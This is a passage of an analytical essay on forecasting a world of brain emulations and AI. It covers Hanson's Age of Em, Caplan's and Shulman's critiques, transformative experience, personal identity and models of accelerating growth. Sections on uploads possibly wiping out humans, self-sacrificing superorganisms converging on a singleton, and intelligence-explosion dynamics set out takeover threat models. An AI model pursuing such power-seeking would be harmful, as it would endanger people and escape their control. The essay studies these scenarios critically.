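He gets a similar figure from history. The forager population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population every 1,000 years, and the industrial economy every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold and then about 67-fold, and another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks. Hanson admits that these are "poorly understood empirical regularities taken from only a few data points". At one doubling a month, output would rise 4,096-fold in a year and about 17 million-fold in two. Reason's *Artificial Robot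 Brains Take Over the World* gives the two-year figure as thousands to perhaps billions.

Each past era lasted roughly seven to ten economic doublings. If the era of uploaded minds does too, it will end within a year or two, and Hanson expects something even stranger to follow.

The typical upload would run at about 1,000 times human speed, a figure based on both physics and the growth estimate. A person reacts in about a tenth of a second, so an upload at that speed would react in a ten-thousandth of a second, long enough for light to travel 15 kilometres and back. Uploads within that distance of each other could meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay, but much faster ones could not. Much slower uploads would find their jobs changing during their careers. A career of 100 subjective years takes 37 days at 1,000 times human speed, during which the economy doubles about once, but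 at human speed it would span 1,200 doublings. A month would feel like 83 years to the typical upload, so its world would seem more stable than ours.

| Feature | Hanson's figure | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Typical speed | 1,000 times human | Signal delays across a city, and how fast jobs change |
| Range of speeds | A million times slower to a million times faster | Running cost stays proportional to speed over this range |
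| Height of a robotic body | About 2 mm at the typical speed | Bodies that feel natural shrink as minds speed up |
| Wages | Within about a factor of four of running cost | Competition among copies |
| Economic doubling time | About a month | Factory duplication times and past eras |
| Working day | Perhaps 12 subjective hours | Selection for productive people |
| Length of the era | A year or two | Number of doublings in past eras |

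Hanson's figure for working hours depends on his view of human nature, but his figures for speed and size depend mostly on engineering and would be nearly as reliable even if he were wrong about human nature.

Most uploads would have office jobs, and would both work and relax in virtual realities free of hunger and pain. At any moment most would be "spurs", copies that do a task for an hour or a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. Even so, most would remember plenty of recent leisure. For example, an upload might take a day off and then split into 100 copies that each work for a day. All 100 would remember the day off, although they would have spent 100 of their combined 101 days working.

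Hanson has less to say about ordinary humans. They could not earn wages, but they would own capital in an economy that doubles every month, so he expects most of them to live in comfortable retirement far from the upload cities. Anyone who owned nothing and relied on wages would be in trouble, so he advises people to diversify beforehand. According to the official page for his book, *The Age of Em*, outcomes for humans are harder to predict because humans are marginal to this world. Most readers probably care more about those outcomes than about anything else in the forecast.

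### Does social science still apply?

Some readers of Hanson's drafts told him that nobody can foresee social change, or at least not among creatures smarter than us. He replied that past forecasters had foreseen some social effects of disruptive technologies, if only dimly.

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, made more specific criticisms. *Book Review* (2016) quotes him as saying that his standard reaction to Hanson's research is "No way! Impossible!", after which he thinks about it for years. In June 2016 he published ten criticisms at Econlib (2016). He observed that many of the book's arguments are analogies: humans typically do X in situation Y, and uploads are copies of humans, so uploads will typically do X in situation Y too.

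Hanson predicts that uploads will tend to be married, religious and early risers, because these traits go with productivity today. Suppose the correlation between religiousness and productivity is a weak 0.2. The thousand most productive of eight billion people are more than five standard deviations above average in productivity. If the same straight-line relation held at that extreme, about 85% of them would be more religious than average. A weak tendency can support a fairly confident forecast, but only if it holds among people far more productive than any who have been studied.

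The tendency also has to hold among uploads. If marriage makes people productive because spouses share the housework and nurse each other through illness, it will do little for uploads, who never clean or fall ill. The wage argument is much more robust because it requires only lenders who want a return and a few uploads willing to be copied.

Human psychology would also stop applying to uploads if they were no longer human. A review on the Bayesian Investor blog, also titled *The Age of Em* (2016), identifies the most uncertain assumptions as those that imply human-level intelligence is hard to understand. Hanson thinks the brain's complexity will limit what engineers can change. Uploads might lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting, but probably not whole human abilities.

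Hanson's other premises make this hard to sustain for long. In 1994 he noted that experimenters could change an upload's values with something like drugs or even torture, then restore the original and try again. At 1,000 times human speed, a two-year era gives researchers 2,000 subjective years to do this. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon presented joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman and concluded that brain emulation is "not a stable resting point". Hanson would agree that it doesn't last, since his era ends after a year or two of calendar time. But if researchers redesign minds early in that period, most of his psychology and sociology never applies.

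### Docile slaves or dangerous neighbours

Caplan (Econlib, July 2016) thinks uploads would be slaves. Moral and legal barriers aside, he thinks the only self-interested reason not to treat workers as slaves is that employers don't know how much each worker can do. Copying would remove that obstacle, because an employer could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives to excel, record what they achieve, and then threaten every later copy with horrible pain for falling short. He expects few people to see uploads as human, so the law would not protect them. He also expects their makers to choose docile personalities from the start, as farmers have done with animals, so there would be little danger of revolt.

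Hanson replied that enslaving uploads would bring owners little profit, though he never claimed that uploads would be free. An owner gains only the difference between what a worker produces and what it costs to keep, which is small when wages are close to running costs. But his own estimate allows for larger profits. If wages were four times the running cost, an owner could keep three quarters of what a free upload would earn.

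He also read about and summarized the economics of slavery. In *Caplan Debate Status* he reported that he still could not find a rationale for the claim that all uploads would be fully slaves. He found even less support for the idea that they would be too docile to have human-like personalities. Very creative or senior work may require independent thinking, which would give employers a reason not to breed uploads for obedience alone.

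As *Caplan Audits Age of Em* records, Caplan said that if makers copied the most "robot-like" people and treated them as slaves, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong. Hanson didn't think docility mattered much for most of his book. Cooling systems, speeds and growth rates would be much the same under slavery, but clan politics, contracts and leisure would differ. Caplan also pointed out that no simple standard academic theory says which people would get copied. This is a problem for a method that relies on standard theories, because many later conclusions depend on the answer.

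In his second June post at Econlib (2016), Caplan argued that if uploads were as human as Hanson describes, they would probably wipe out biological humans within a year. After the two debated in October, Caplan reported at Econlib (2016) that Hanson gave this a 30% chance. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%, which is still a very high probability for a scenario in which most humans retire comfortably.

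In 1994 Hanson had compared an upload revolt to short people killing all the tall people overnight. Short people don't do this, partly because another group, such as blond people, might be killed next, and partly because some of their best friends are tall. He thought violence was more common between groups that live apart, so the best protection was to let uploads live, work and trade with everyone else. By that standard his later forecast is worrying, because in it humans live far from the upload cities and do none of the same jobs. In the book he relies instead on institutions such as property rights, which uploads would need among themselves and which could also protect humans, much as they protect retired people now. But uploads would go through 1,000 years of history in one calendar year, and few human institutions have lasted that long.

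### Ten steps at 90%

As with Bostrom's track hypothesis, confidence falls with every judgement that a forecast needs. If a conclusion takes ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If each step in a forecast is 90% likely to be right given that the earlier ones are, a twenty-step forecast has a 12% chance of being right throughout. For even a ten-step forecast to have a 50% chance, each step must be about 93% likely. That much confidence is hard to justify when applying sociology to a society that has never existed.

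Hanson tells readers that they can skip around in his book because sections rarely depend much on earlier ones. Many of its conclusions do share premises, though. Suppose 100 conclusions all depend on the same two assumptions, each 70% likely, and each conclusion also needs a further step of its own that is 80% likely. Every conclusion then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 39%, so we should expect 39 of them to be true. But they will mostly be right or wrong together. About half the time both assumptions hold and some 80 conclusions are right, and otherwise very few may be.

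Multiplying the probabilities can also make a forecast look worse than it is, because a conclusion may be true even if the argument for it fails. If Caplan is right about slavery, free uploads will not bid wages down, but employers will still get labour for little more than the cost of running the uploads. A probability of 35% is also informative if the conclusion is specific enough. Someone who has good reasons to raise the probability of a detailed scenario from 1% to 35% has learned a great deal about the future, even though the scenario will probably not happen.

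### Shulman's superorganisms

If two people working separately from the same premise predicted the same society, that would be some evidence that the premise constrains the answer. The best available comparison is Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which also starts from cheap copying, fierce competition and an economy that might double in weeks.

Shulman considers what an employer could do with uploads that don't mind being deleted. Human productivity varies greatly with tiredness and boredom, so the employer would save an upload's state when it was most productive, then start a fresh copy from that state for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour. The employer could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best student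 as the template for the next round, and delete the others.

Uploads who cared about their own survival would try to escape such treatment. Shulman therefore expects competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related uploads whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. When wages barely cover running costs, even a modest productivity advantage lets one group outbid another for hardware.

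Shulman extends the argument to war. If one country could destroy another by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population, people who want to survive would be horrified. A superorganism could replace its losses with new copies, so it might consider the exchange worthwhile. Superorganisms could also keep agreements that humans can't, because joint teams of inspectors could regularly return to a saved state, which would keep their loyalties from changing. Shulman thinks such teams might eventually bind all the rival groups into a singleton.

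Hanson disagreed, arguing in *Shulman On Superorgs* that property, contracts and trade would capture most of the same gains. An upload could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for itself. This requires some acceptance of death, which is a much weaker demand than total devotion to a group. Members of teams and firms share values more closely than members of nations do, which suggests to him that keeping values aligned gets harder as groups grow. An employer that keeps returning to one saved template might also lose what the other copies learned, because people may not know how to merge their skills into one mind.

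Both forecasts include mass copying, wages near running costs, very fast growth, and many copies that exist only for a short task. They differ on whether power stays divided among competing groups or ends up with a singleton. That difference would matter more to humans than any of the shared predictions.

Even the agreement between Hanson and Shulman is weak evidence, because Shulman relied on earlier work. He cites Hanson for the fall in wages and the rate of growth, and the 1994 article for the comparison with a forgotten night out. At most, the agreement shows that a second careful reader checked the argument and found it plausible. Even forecasters who had never heard of each other could agree on a wrong forecast, because they would share the same textbooks.

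### If AI comes first

Uploads require three technologies: cheap, fast computers, detailed brain scans, and good models of how brain cells behave. Computers are the most advanced of the three. In 1994 Hanson gave the example of a brain model that needs 10¹⁵ instructions per second and 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory. A single high-end AI chip now performs about that many simple operations per second, but 10¹⁵ bits is 125 terabytes, hundreds of times the memory such a chip has. Other estimates of what a brain model needs are far higher.

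Scanning is still far from capturing a whole human brain. In 1986 biologists published a wiring map of the nervous system of a roundworm, which has 302 neurons. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and in April 2025 the MICrONS project published one of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and takes up more than a million cubic millimetres.

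Cell models are probably the least advanced of the three. A wiring map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. Researchers have used simplified simulations based on the fly's wiring map to predict correctly which neurons take part in some feeding and grooming behaviour. These simulations don't reproduce what a particular fly had learned, so they are not yet uploads even of a fly. By late 2026 nobody had demonstrated an upload of a mouse, let alone a person.

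AI has advanced much faster than Hanson expected. He based his 1994 premise on an impression he had formed over nine years of AI research, and noted that many other AI researchers disagreed. In the book he still expected other AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when uploads arrived. By 2026, language models were helping to prove new theorems. They cannot do every job that people do, but they are clearly much closer to that than neuroscientists are to copying a human brain, so uploads will probably not come first.

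If so, nobody will be able to score most of Hanson's forecast, because its condition will not have been met. Superhuman AI might work out how to emulate brains, but those uploads would enter an economy that already had machine workers. No employer would pay an upload more than it cost to have an AI do the same job, and that wage might not cover the cost of the upload's hardware. There would be no reason to expect a thousand clans of elite workers.

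The economic part of the argument carries over fairly well to AI. AI workers are also software that their owners can copy, so competition should push the price of their labour towards the cost of running them. Unlike the lawyer's copies, they do not need extra income to make life worthwhile. An Open Philanthropy grant document describes a plan for Hanson to analyse a world dominated by AI software in which no single actor controls the process. In a later statement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects a transition lasting roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries, after which the economy may double every few months or faster. Shulman's argument carries over too, since he applied it to intelligent programs of any kind in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010).

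Hanson's account of upload psychology does not carry over to AI workers. He could say that uploads would want friends, status and time off because the people they were copied from wanted them. A forecaster who predicts the same of an AI worker has to show that its training gave it those wants.

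## Can we know what augmented, copied or largely online lives would be like?

In Hanson's forecast, uploads work and relax in virtual surroundings without hunger or pain. A reader could accept every detail and still not know what it is like to be one of a hundred copies, or whether such a life is worth having. Bostrom allowed for this in 1998, when he distinguished predicting how posthumans behave from understanding what they experience.

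An outsider can check some of what makes a life good, such as how long it lasts and whether the person can leave a job they hate. The rest depends on how the life feels and on the standards we judge it by, and new technology might change both.

### Experiences nobody can imagine beforehand

In an influential 2014 book, the philosopher L. A. Paul described experiences that change people in two ways. An experience is epistemically transformative if someone can learn what it is like only by having it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives her example of eating durian, a fruit. Friends may say that it smells like dead rats, or that people either love or despise it, but someone who has never eaten it still won't know what it tastes like or whether they will enjoy it. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what someone cares about most. Paul calls an experience transformative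 if it does both, and her main example is having a child.

She thinks such experiences cause trouble for rational choice. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, sets out her reasoning. A rational person gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. To find out how much they would value living through an outcome, they imagine it. If they can't imagine it, they can't give it a value to include in the sum.

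Suppose someone thinks that uploading has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of killing them, which they value at −100. If they would value life as an upload at v, the expected value of uploading is

0.8v − 20,

compared with 0 for staying as they are. They should upload only if v is above 25. Better scanners might raise the 80%, but no engineering result would tell them v. Knowing that uploads live longer doesn't settle the matter either, because the experience might be bad enough to outweigh the extra years. And if uploading changed what they wanted, they would also have to decide whether to use their present preferences or their later ones.

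This is a form of unawareness about one's own life, and Villiger notes that some philosophers see it as one case of the more general problem of how to act when you expect to discover possibilities you can't yet list.

How well Paul's account fits depends on the technology. An upload that ran at ordinary speed in a convincing simulated body might notice almost no difference, so uploading itself could reveal less than tasting durian for the first time. The new experiences would come later, perhaps when the upload met its own copy. A better memory is also fairly easy to imagine, but a new sense is much harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* treats gaining or losing a sense as the case where the usual replies to Paul are weakest.

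The change might also be gradual. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that many transformative experiences build up over time. Love often does. Having coffee with a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, but after several decades together a couple may have lives that neither could have imagined at the start. Schneider and Mandik (2018), in *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, describe a person who augments themselves gradually, starting with an internet connection in the retina and some extra circuits for working memory, and who is made of silicon a little over two centuries later. Someone who has had the first nine upgrades may have a good idea of what the tenth will be like, but that doesn't help a person who is considering the first and wants to know where the series leads.

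### Asking someone who has been through it

Many critics think Paul underrates what people can learn from others. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. It still seems sensible to look. If so, people can roughly estimate v from others' reports, even when those reports can't convey what the experience is like.

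The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested the value of such reports in 2009. They asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. Some of the women saw his photograph and read his personal profile. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, and their predictions were more accurate. In a second experiment, men and women predicted how they would feel after a peer evaluated them. Again, knowing how someone else had felt helped more than seeing the evaluation in advance. The participants still believed that information about the event itself would be the better guide.

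People also make systematic mistakes when they imagine more serious changes. Villiger cites research in which people with paraplegia, kidney failure or cancer rated their wellbeing higher than healthy people predicted when imagining the same condition. By analogy, a life without a biological body may sound worse to us than it would seem to someone living it. Patients may give higher ratings partly because they have come to want different things, in which case both groups might be right by their own standards.

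A 2022 analysis by Marvin Mathony and Michael Messerli, described by Villiger, found that people predict their feelings about transformative events no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This weakens Paul's claim about events such as having a child. But people remain human through those events, as they do through speed dates. A stranger's report is useful because strangers mostly react as we do, and we can't assume that a mind with a different design would.

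Reports can also mislead when they come from the wrong group. The Stanford entry gives an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't conclude that she has a 50% chance of a miraculous experience. Early uploads might likewise be enthusiasts or people who were about to die, and an ordinary healthy person might learn very little from their reports.

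Nobody has uploaded yet, so there are no reports of what it is like. People with cochlear implants can describe how it feels when electronics feed signals into the nervous system. Their accounts help somewhat in thinking about augmentation, but these people still have their own brains. Researchers might upload a mouse first, but a mouse couldn't describe the result, so the first person to upload will have nobody to ask.

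The first human upload would probably talk about how it felt, but its reports would be hard to interpret. If the software reproduces everything in the brain that controls speech, the upload will say it feels fine whenever the original person would have, whether or not it feels anything. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, is confident that uploads would be conscious, because he thinks consciousness depends on how a mind functions, not on what it is made of. Schneider and Mandik are less sure. They describe a cautious policy of avoiding such changes until someone has confirmed that consciousness survives, and contrast it with "metaphysical daring", which means betting that it does.

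Mandik adds that daring people may become more numerous because they will make more copies of themselves. We can make this prediction about behaviour without settling whether uploading preserves the person. If the prediction is right, most uploads will believe that it does, whether or not that is true, so their opinions would be little evidence either way.

Unenhanced people might also be unable to judge reports from highly augmented people. Schneider and Mandik imagine that by 2250 some humans have become superintelligent and announce that they have solved the problem of free will. The solution is obvious to them but sounds like gibberish to everyone else, so they beg the others to upgrade in order to understand it. An unenhanced person can't tell whether this is a great insight or a fault in the upgrade. A computer could check a proof written in Lean, but nobody has a similar checker for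 philosophy, or for the claim that life after an upgrade is wonderful.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution relies on a higher-order preference, a preference about what to experience or want. She thinks a person can reasonably choose a new kind of life because they want to discover what it is like and who they will become, whether or not it is pleasant.

Villiger reports that few philosophers accepted Paul's solution. If an unknown experience could be bad enough to outweigh a longer life, it could presumably also outweigh the value of discovery. The solution also doesn't help someone choose between two new kinds of life, such as uploading and acquiring an extra sense, because either would be a discovery. Even if Paul is right, she has shown only that choosing without foresight can be reasonable.

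The philosopher Richard Pettigrew takes more account of what the later self will want. He would collect evidence on how people's preferences change, then combine the values of the present and future selves, giving each a weight. Suppose someone's present self values becoming an upload at −4 and their future self would value it at 8, while both value staying human at 0. With equal weights, uploading scores

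0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 8 = 2,

so they should do it. If the present self has a weight of 0.7, the score is −0.4 and they should not. Paul objects that this treats a person's future selves like other people whose interests they have to balance.

Uploading adds a difficulty that parenthood doesn't have. If engineers could adjust an upload's preferences, they could make it rate almost any life an 8, including one of endless work. Its contentment would then be much weaker evidence that its life was good.

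### Would "we" be the ones who cross?

Lorrey hoped that people's horizon would recede as they became more intelligent. In the emails by Finney and colleagues, Vinge replied that they might not be the same people by then. He compared the transition to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, since it includes everything the embryo was, but he thought the change was too large to describe as a moving horizon.

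Vinge also considered distributed computer systems, in which programs run across many machines and have no fixed boundaries. If some of these programs matched or exceeded the power of a human mind, he expected "weird things" to happen to the idea of a lasting self. He therefore found it hard to see the transition as "us" moving along to better things.

Vinge raised a related problem about immortality in his 1993 essay. He argued that a mind that stayed the same size would start to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, so anyone who wanted to live indefinitely would have to grow. He asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown great enough could have for the one it started as.

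Some philosophers would reply that "the same person" has two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one account in which someone can continue to exist while losing the goals, preferences and outlook that matter to their self-interest. In a story by Derek Parfit that shows why this might matter, a young Russian socialist expects to inherit a fortune and fears it will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Knowing that someone with his name and memories will live comfortably on the estate does not console him.

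Psychologists have found that people regard moral character and personality as especially central to the self. Most people would therefore probably feel that a much better memory had improved them, but might feel that an upgrade that made them cruel had replaced them with someone else. This suggests that how much a person's intelligence increases is a poor measure of how much of that person survives the change.

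Copying makes the problem harder. Suppose a woman makes ten uploads of herself and asks a perfect forecaster whether she will be happy. The forecaster tells her that seven of the uploads will be happy and three miserable. If she survives as all ten, the answer is both yes and no. If she survives as exactly one and has no idea which, her chance of being happy may be 70%. If she survives as none of them, she won't exist to be happy. The forecaster can know everything that will happen in all ten lives and still not know which of these answers is right. Merging causes a similar difficulty, since a mind made from two people may remember having wanted opposite things.

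Vinge's comparison gives less support to his wider claim that the future is unknowable. An embryologist can describe an embryo's growth week by week, though the embryo can't foresee anything. A change can therefore be highly predictable even if it is too great for anyone to survive as the same self. The comparison does undermine the hope that we needn't worry about our present ignorance because we will understand everything after the change, but only because the one who understands may be someone else. Adults also have more to lose than embryos, which have no plans or loyalties that a successor could abandon.

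### Life inside a virtual society

Hutter asks what a society of software minds would look like to outsiders and to its own members. He suggests picturing the online world Second Life populated by uploads.

What outsiders could learn depends first on where the extra computing power comes from. If the society keeps converting more matter into computers, outsiders will have to compete with it for resources, and Hutter thinks they will probably only be able to flee, and not for long. If it instead makes a fixed amount of matter compute more efficiently, outsiders can watch safely, but they will soon be unable to follow events. They could record what happens and play it back slowly, but if the society runs at 1,000 times human speed, one day's recording would take 1,000 days to watch, during which the society would live through more than 2,700 years. Eventually even the recording equipment would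 be too slow, and outsiders could measure only broad physical properties, such as the heat the computers give off.

Hutter adds an argument from information theory. Efficient societies have reasons to compress their data by replacing every pattern with a shorter description. Perfectly compressed data has no patterns left, so it looks like random noise. Anyone with the right program could still decompress it, but outsiders without it might not even recognise that they were looking at a society.

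Members of a posthuman society might find life quite ordinary. If their minds, surroundings and clocks all speed up together, they notice no difference except that the outside world seems slower. If the society uses the extra computing power to create more members, no individual becomes faster or cleverer. So the fact that a society baffles outsiders is weak evidence that life in it is strange. Anyone who compares us to goldfish trying to understand humans needs to say whether posthuman life would be hard to understand because it is alien or merely because it is fast.

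Hutter's picture of ordinary life holds only if the members start out roughly human in a roughly human world. He expects competition to then favor members who want more computing power. He thinks such a world would be neither heaven nor hell, because the winners would enjoy the struggle and the losers would hate it. He admits that a world with one mind, or a very powerful government, could be quite different and more peaceful.

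Some people think life in a virtual world would be second-rate however pleasant it felt. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could make someone believe they were writing a great novel while they floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them.

Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual worlds needn't be like Nozick's experience machine, whose user follows a script. People in a virtual world can make their own decisions and form real friendships with each other. He considers a virtual house a real digital object, so someone who spends a year building one has really built something. He concludes that a life in virtual reality can be fully meaningful, although present technology leaves out much of what the body can feel. Someone who values wild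 nature for its own sake would still lose something, however good the simulation was.

I find his reply convincing against the charge that virtual life must be an illusion, but it doesn't show that the virtual lives people actually lead will be good. That depends on things like who owns the servers and whether members can leave. For biological people, at least, virtual life is the easiest kind of new life to investigate, because they can spend a month mostly online, log off, and compare it with their life before. The comparison becomes less reliable if they stay for years, because they may stop wanting what they gave up.

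### When the standards change too

Hutter expects copying to change the standards for a good life, which have so far stayed fixed while the lives changed. He thinks we value life partly because people are slow and expensive to replace, so the motive to value each mind will weaken when minds become as easy to copy as files. In his view, people may come to accept freezing, modifying or even killing an AI that has a backup, and laws against experiments on intelligent software may never appear.

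Backups would change how people treated risk. If a sport kills one participant in 1,000, someone with 50 years left to live loses about 18 days on average by taking part once. An upload that makes a backup every night and regards the restored copy as itself would lose at most one day in a fatal accident, so its average loss is under a minute and a half. It would have reason to accept dangers more than 10,000 times as great. An upload that regards the copy as somebody else would still lose the 18 days. If Mandik is right about selection, regarding the copy as oneself would become the common attitude.

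Cheap copying doesn't imply that lives would lose their moral worth. Hutter compares lives to things such as books and physical labour, whose prices fell when machines could supply them, but a price reflects how easily a buyer can get a substitute. Nobody thinks it is less wrong to hurt a child who has an identical twin. An upload that could suffer would suffer just as much if a thousand others existed. Employers and owners would have a financial motive to ignore this, which makes Hutter's forecast plausible as a prediction about behaviour. But people objected to slavery even though its defenders had strong economic motives.

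Technology has changed moral standards before. Mechanical ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, which raised the question of whether the patient was still alive. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed that doctors should treat such patients as dead, and many countries came to accept this. Someone who understood ventilators in 1950 might well have foreseen the question, but the answer was harder to foresee, partly because the question became urgent only when surgeons learned to transplant organs. Countries with the same machines also answered it differently. Japan, for example, did not allow doctors to take organs from brain-dead donors until 1997.

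We can already list some questions that uploads would raise, such as whether deleting a copy an hour after its creation is murder, and which of two copies owns the original's house. Vinge addressed a related question in 1993, suggesting that future ethics might distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them, so that two minds that shared nearly all their thoughts would count as one. Under such a rule, cutting the connection might be a serious injury that present law has no term for.

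Even if we correctly forecast how morals will change, we would still not know whether the change was for the better. If uploads in 2200 have no qualms about deleting the previous day's copies, we may think they have become callous and they may think we were confused about death, but each side's standards would have been shaped partly by its own technology.

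## Does rapid change put the consequences beyond prediction?

A society's future can be hard to predict even if everyone in it is an ordinary human. Its members may discover things that nobody knows today, or it may change so fast that forecasts go out of date before anyone can use them. If either is enough to make prediction impossible, Vinge could be right that the future is unknowable but wrong about the reason. Superhuman minds would then hinder prediction only by making discoveries and speeding up change, even if people could understand them.

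### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking the view that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to foretell its course, as Marxists claimed to do. In outline:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
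3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

The second premise rests on the logical point that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state a future theory now, with good grounds for accepting it, would already have it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with a conversation set in the Stone Age. Someone predicts that people will invent the wheel within ten years, and a friend asks what a wheel is. To answer, the first person has to describe the rim, the spokes and the axle, and in doing so has already invented the wheel.

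Popper ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it. He thought economists could still predict what would happen under stated conditions.

The physicist David Deutsch developed the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He distinguishes prediction, which draws conclusions about the future from good explanations, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He points out that people in 1900 were unaware that nuclear power or the internet was possible, so they had no view of how likely either was. Deutsch thinks such unawareness biases prophets towards pessimism, since they can foresee problems but not the discoveries that will solve them. For example, in 1798 Thomas Malthus could foresee population growth, but not the fertilisers and crop varieties that would feed the extra people.

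Neither argument supports the event horizon thesis, because both apply to every society that learns. Deutsch also believes people can in principle understand any explanation, so he would reject the goldfish comparison. In his view, superintelligence would add to an ignorance people have always had.

The usual reply is that many forecasts don't depend on what the discoveries are. Computer chips are a good example. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Someone who assumed in 1972 that the number would double every two years would have forecast

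3,500 × 2²⁵ ≈ 117 billion,

which is within 3%. They would have needed no knowledge of the manufacturing methods, most of which nobody had invented.

This example makes forecasting look more reliable than it is, because people remember the trends that lasted. In 1965 Gordon Moore, after whom the trend is named, expected the number of transistors on a chip to double every year, and he didn't change this to every two years until 1975. If he had kept the original rate, his forecast for 2022 would have been too high by a factor of about 35 million. Even a correct forecast of the number of transistors would not have enabled anyone to predict smartphones or social media.

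Forecasters can also foresee some broad effects when many different discoveries would lead to them. If someone finds a much cheaper way to store electricity, solar power will probably meet more of the demand after dark, however the storage works. Popper's conclusion therefore holds only for questions that depend on particular discoveries, which include some of the most important questions about AI. One is whether developers will find a reliable way to give a system the goals they intend, since nobody can describe the missing method in advance.

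### When a curve reaches infinity

The word "singularity" suggests a mathematical reason for ignorance, that some quantity becomes infinite and nothing can follow. Such curves are easy to produce. Suppose that y is the size of the economy compared with today, t is time in years, and

dy/dt = 0.02y², with y = 1 at the start.

The economy grows by 2% a year at first, but the growth rate doubles whenever the economy does. The solution is

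y = 1 / (1 − 0.02t).

| Years from now | Steady growth, dy/dt = 0.02y | Accelerating growth, dy/dt = 0.02y² | The accelerating rule, applied once every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 45 | 2.5 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 2.7 | infinite | 6.1 |
| 75 | 4.5 | no value | about 16,000 |

No economy can be infinite, so the model must stop describing the economy before year 50. As with Kremer's population model, someone with a better equation might still forecast year 51 well.

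In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to about two thousand years of world population estimates, and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Their formula gives about 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were 6.1 billion, and about 27 billion for 2020, when there were 7.8 billion. The United Nations now projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Still, a reader in 1960 could infer from the infinity that something would have to slow population growth within 66 years.

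In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) treats the infinities in models of AI progress the same way. He is not sure that anyone working on these models believes AI capability will become infinite.

He also shows that the infinity is harder to reach than most models imply. Their equations let each improvement feed back instantly, whereas real improvements take time. An AI system has to design its successor, and someone has to train it, before the successor can design anything. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. The last column of the table shows this for a generation time of five years. Growth can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, as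 it does in Solomonoff's series of halving intervals. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring it arbitrarily close to zero, so he takes the default form of an explosion to be growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite.

Without the infinity, growth is still fast, as the figure for year 75 shows, and this kind of growth is still hard to forecast. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.021 and a forecaster uses 0.02. After 25 years her forecast is only 5% too low. After 45 years she expects y to be 10, and it is 18. By year 48 she expects 25, and the true curve has already passed every finite value. But her dates remain fairly accurate. She expects y to pass 1,000 just before year 50, and it actually does between years 47 and 48. So if growth really followed such a curve, people might know roughly when change would become extreme and still have little idea how far it would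 have gone by any particular day.

### Economic models of AI-driven growth

Current models start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones, in which research effort L raises the level of technology A:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here δ is how productive researchers are. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. To apply this to AI, let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers C. Twice the efficiency means twice as many artificial researchers, so L = CA and

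dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. Economists usually express this with the ratio r = λ/β, the "returns to research effort". If r is above 1, the additional researchers more than make up for research getting harder.

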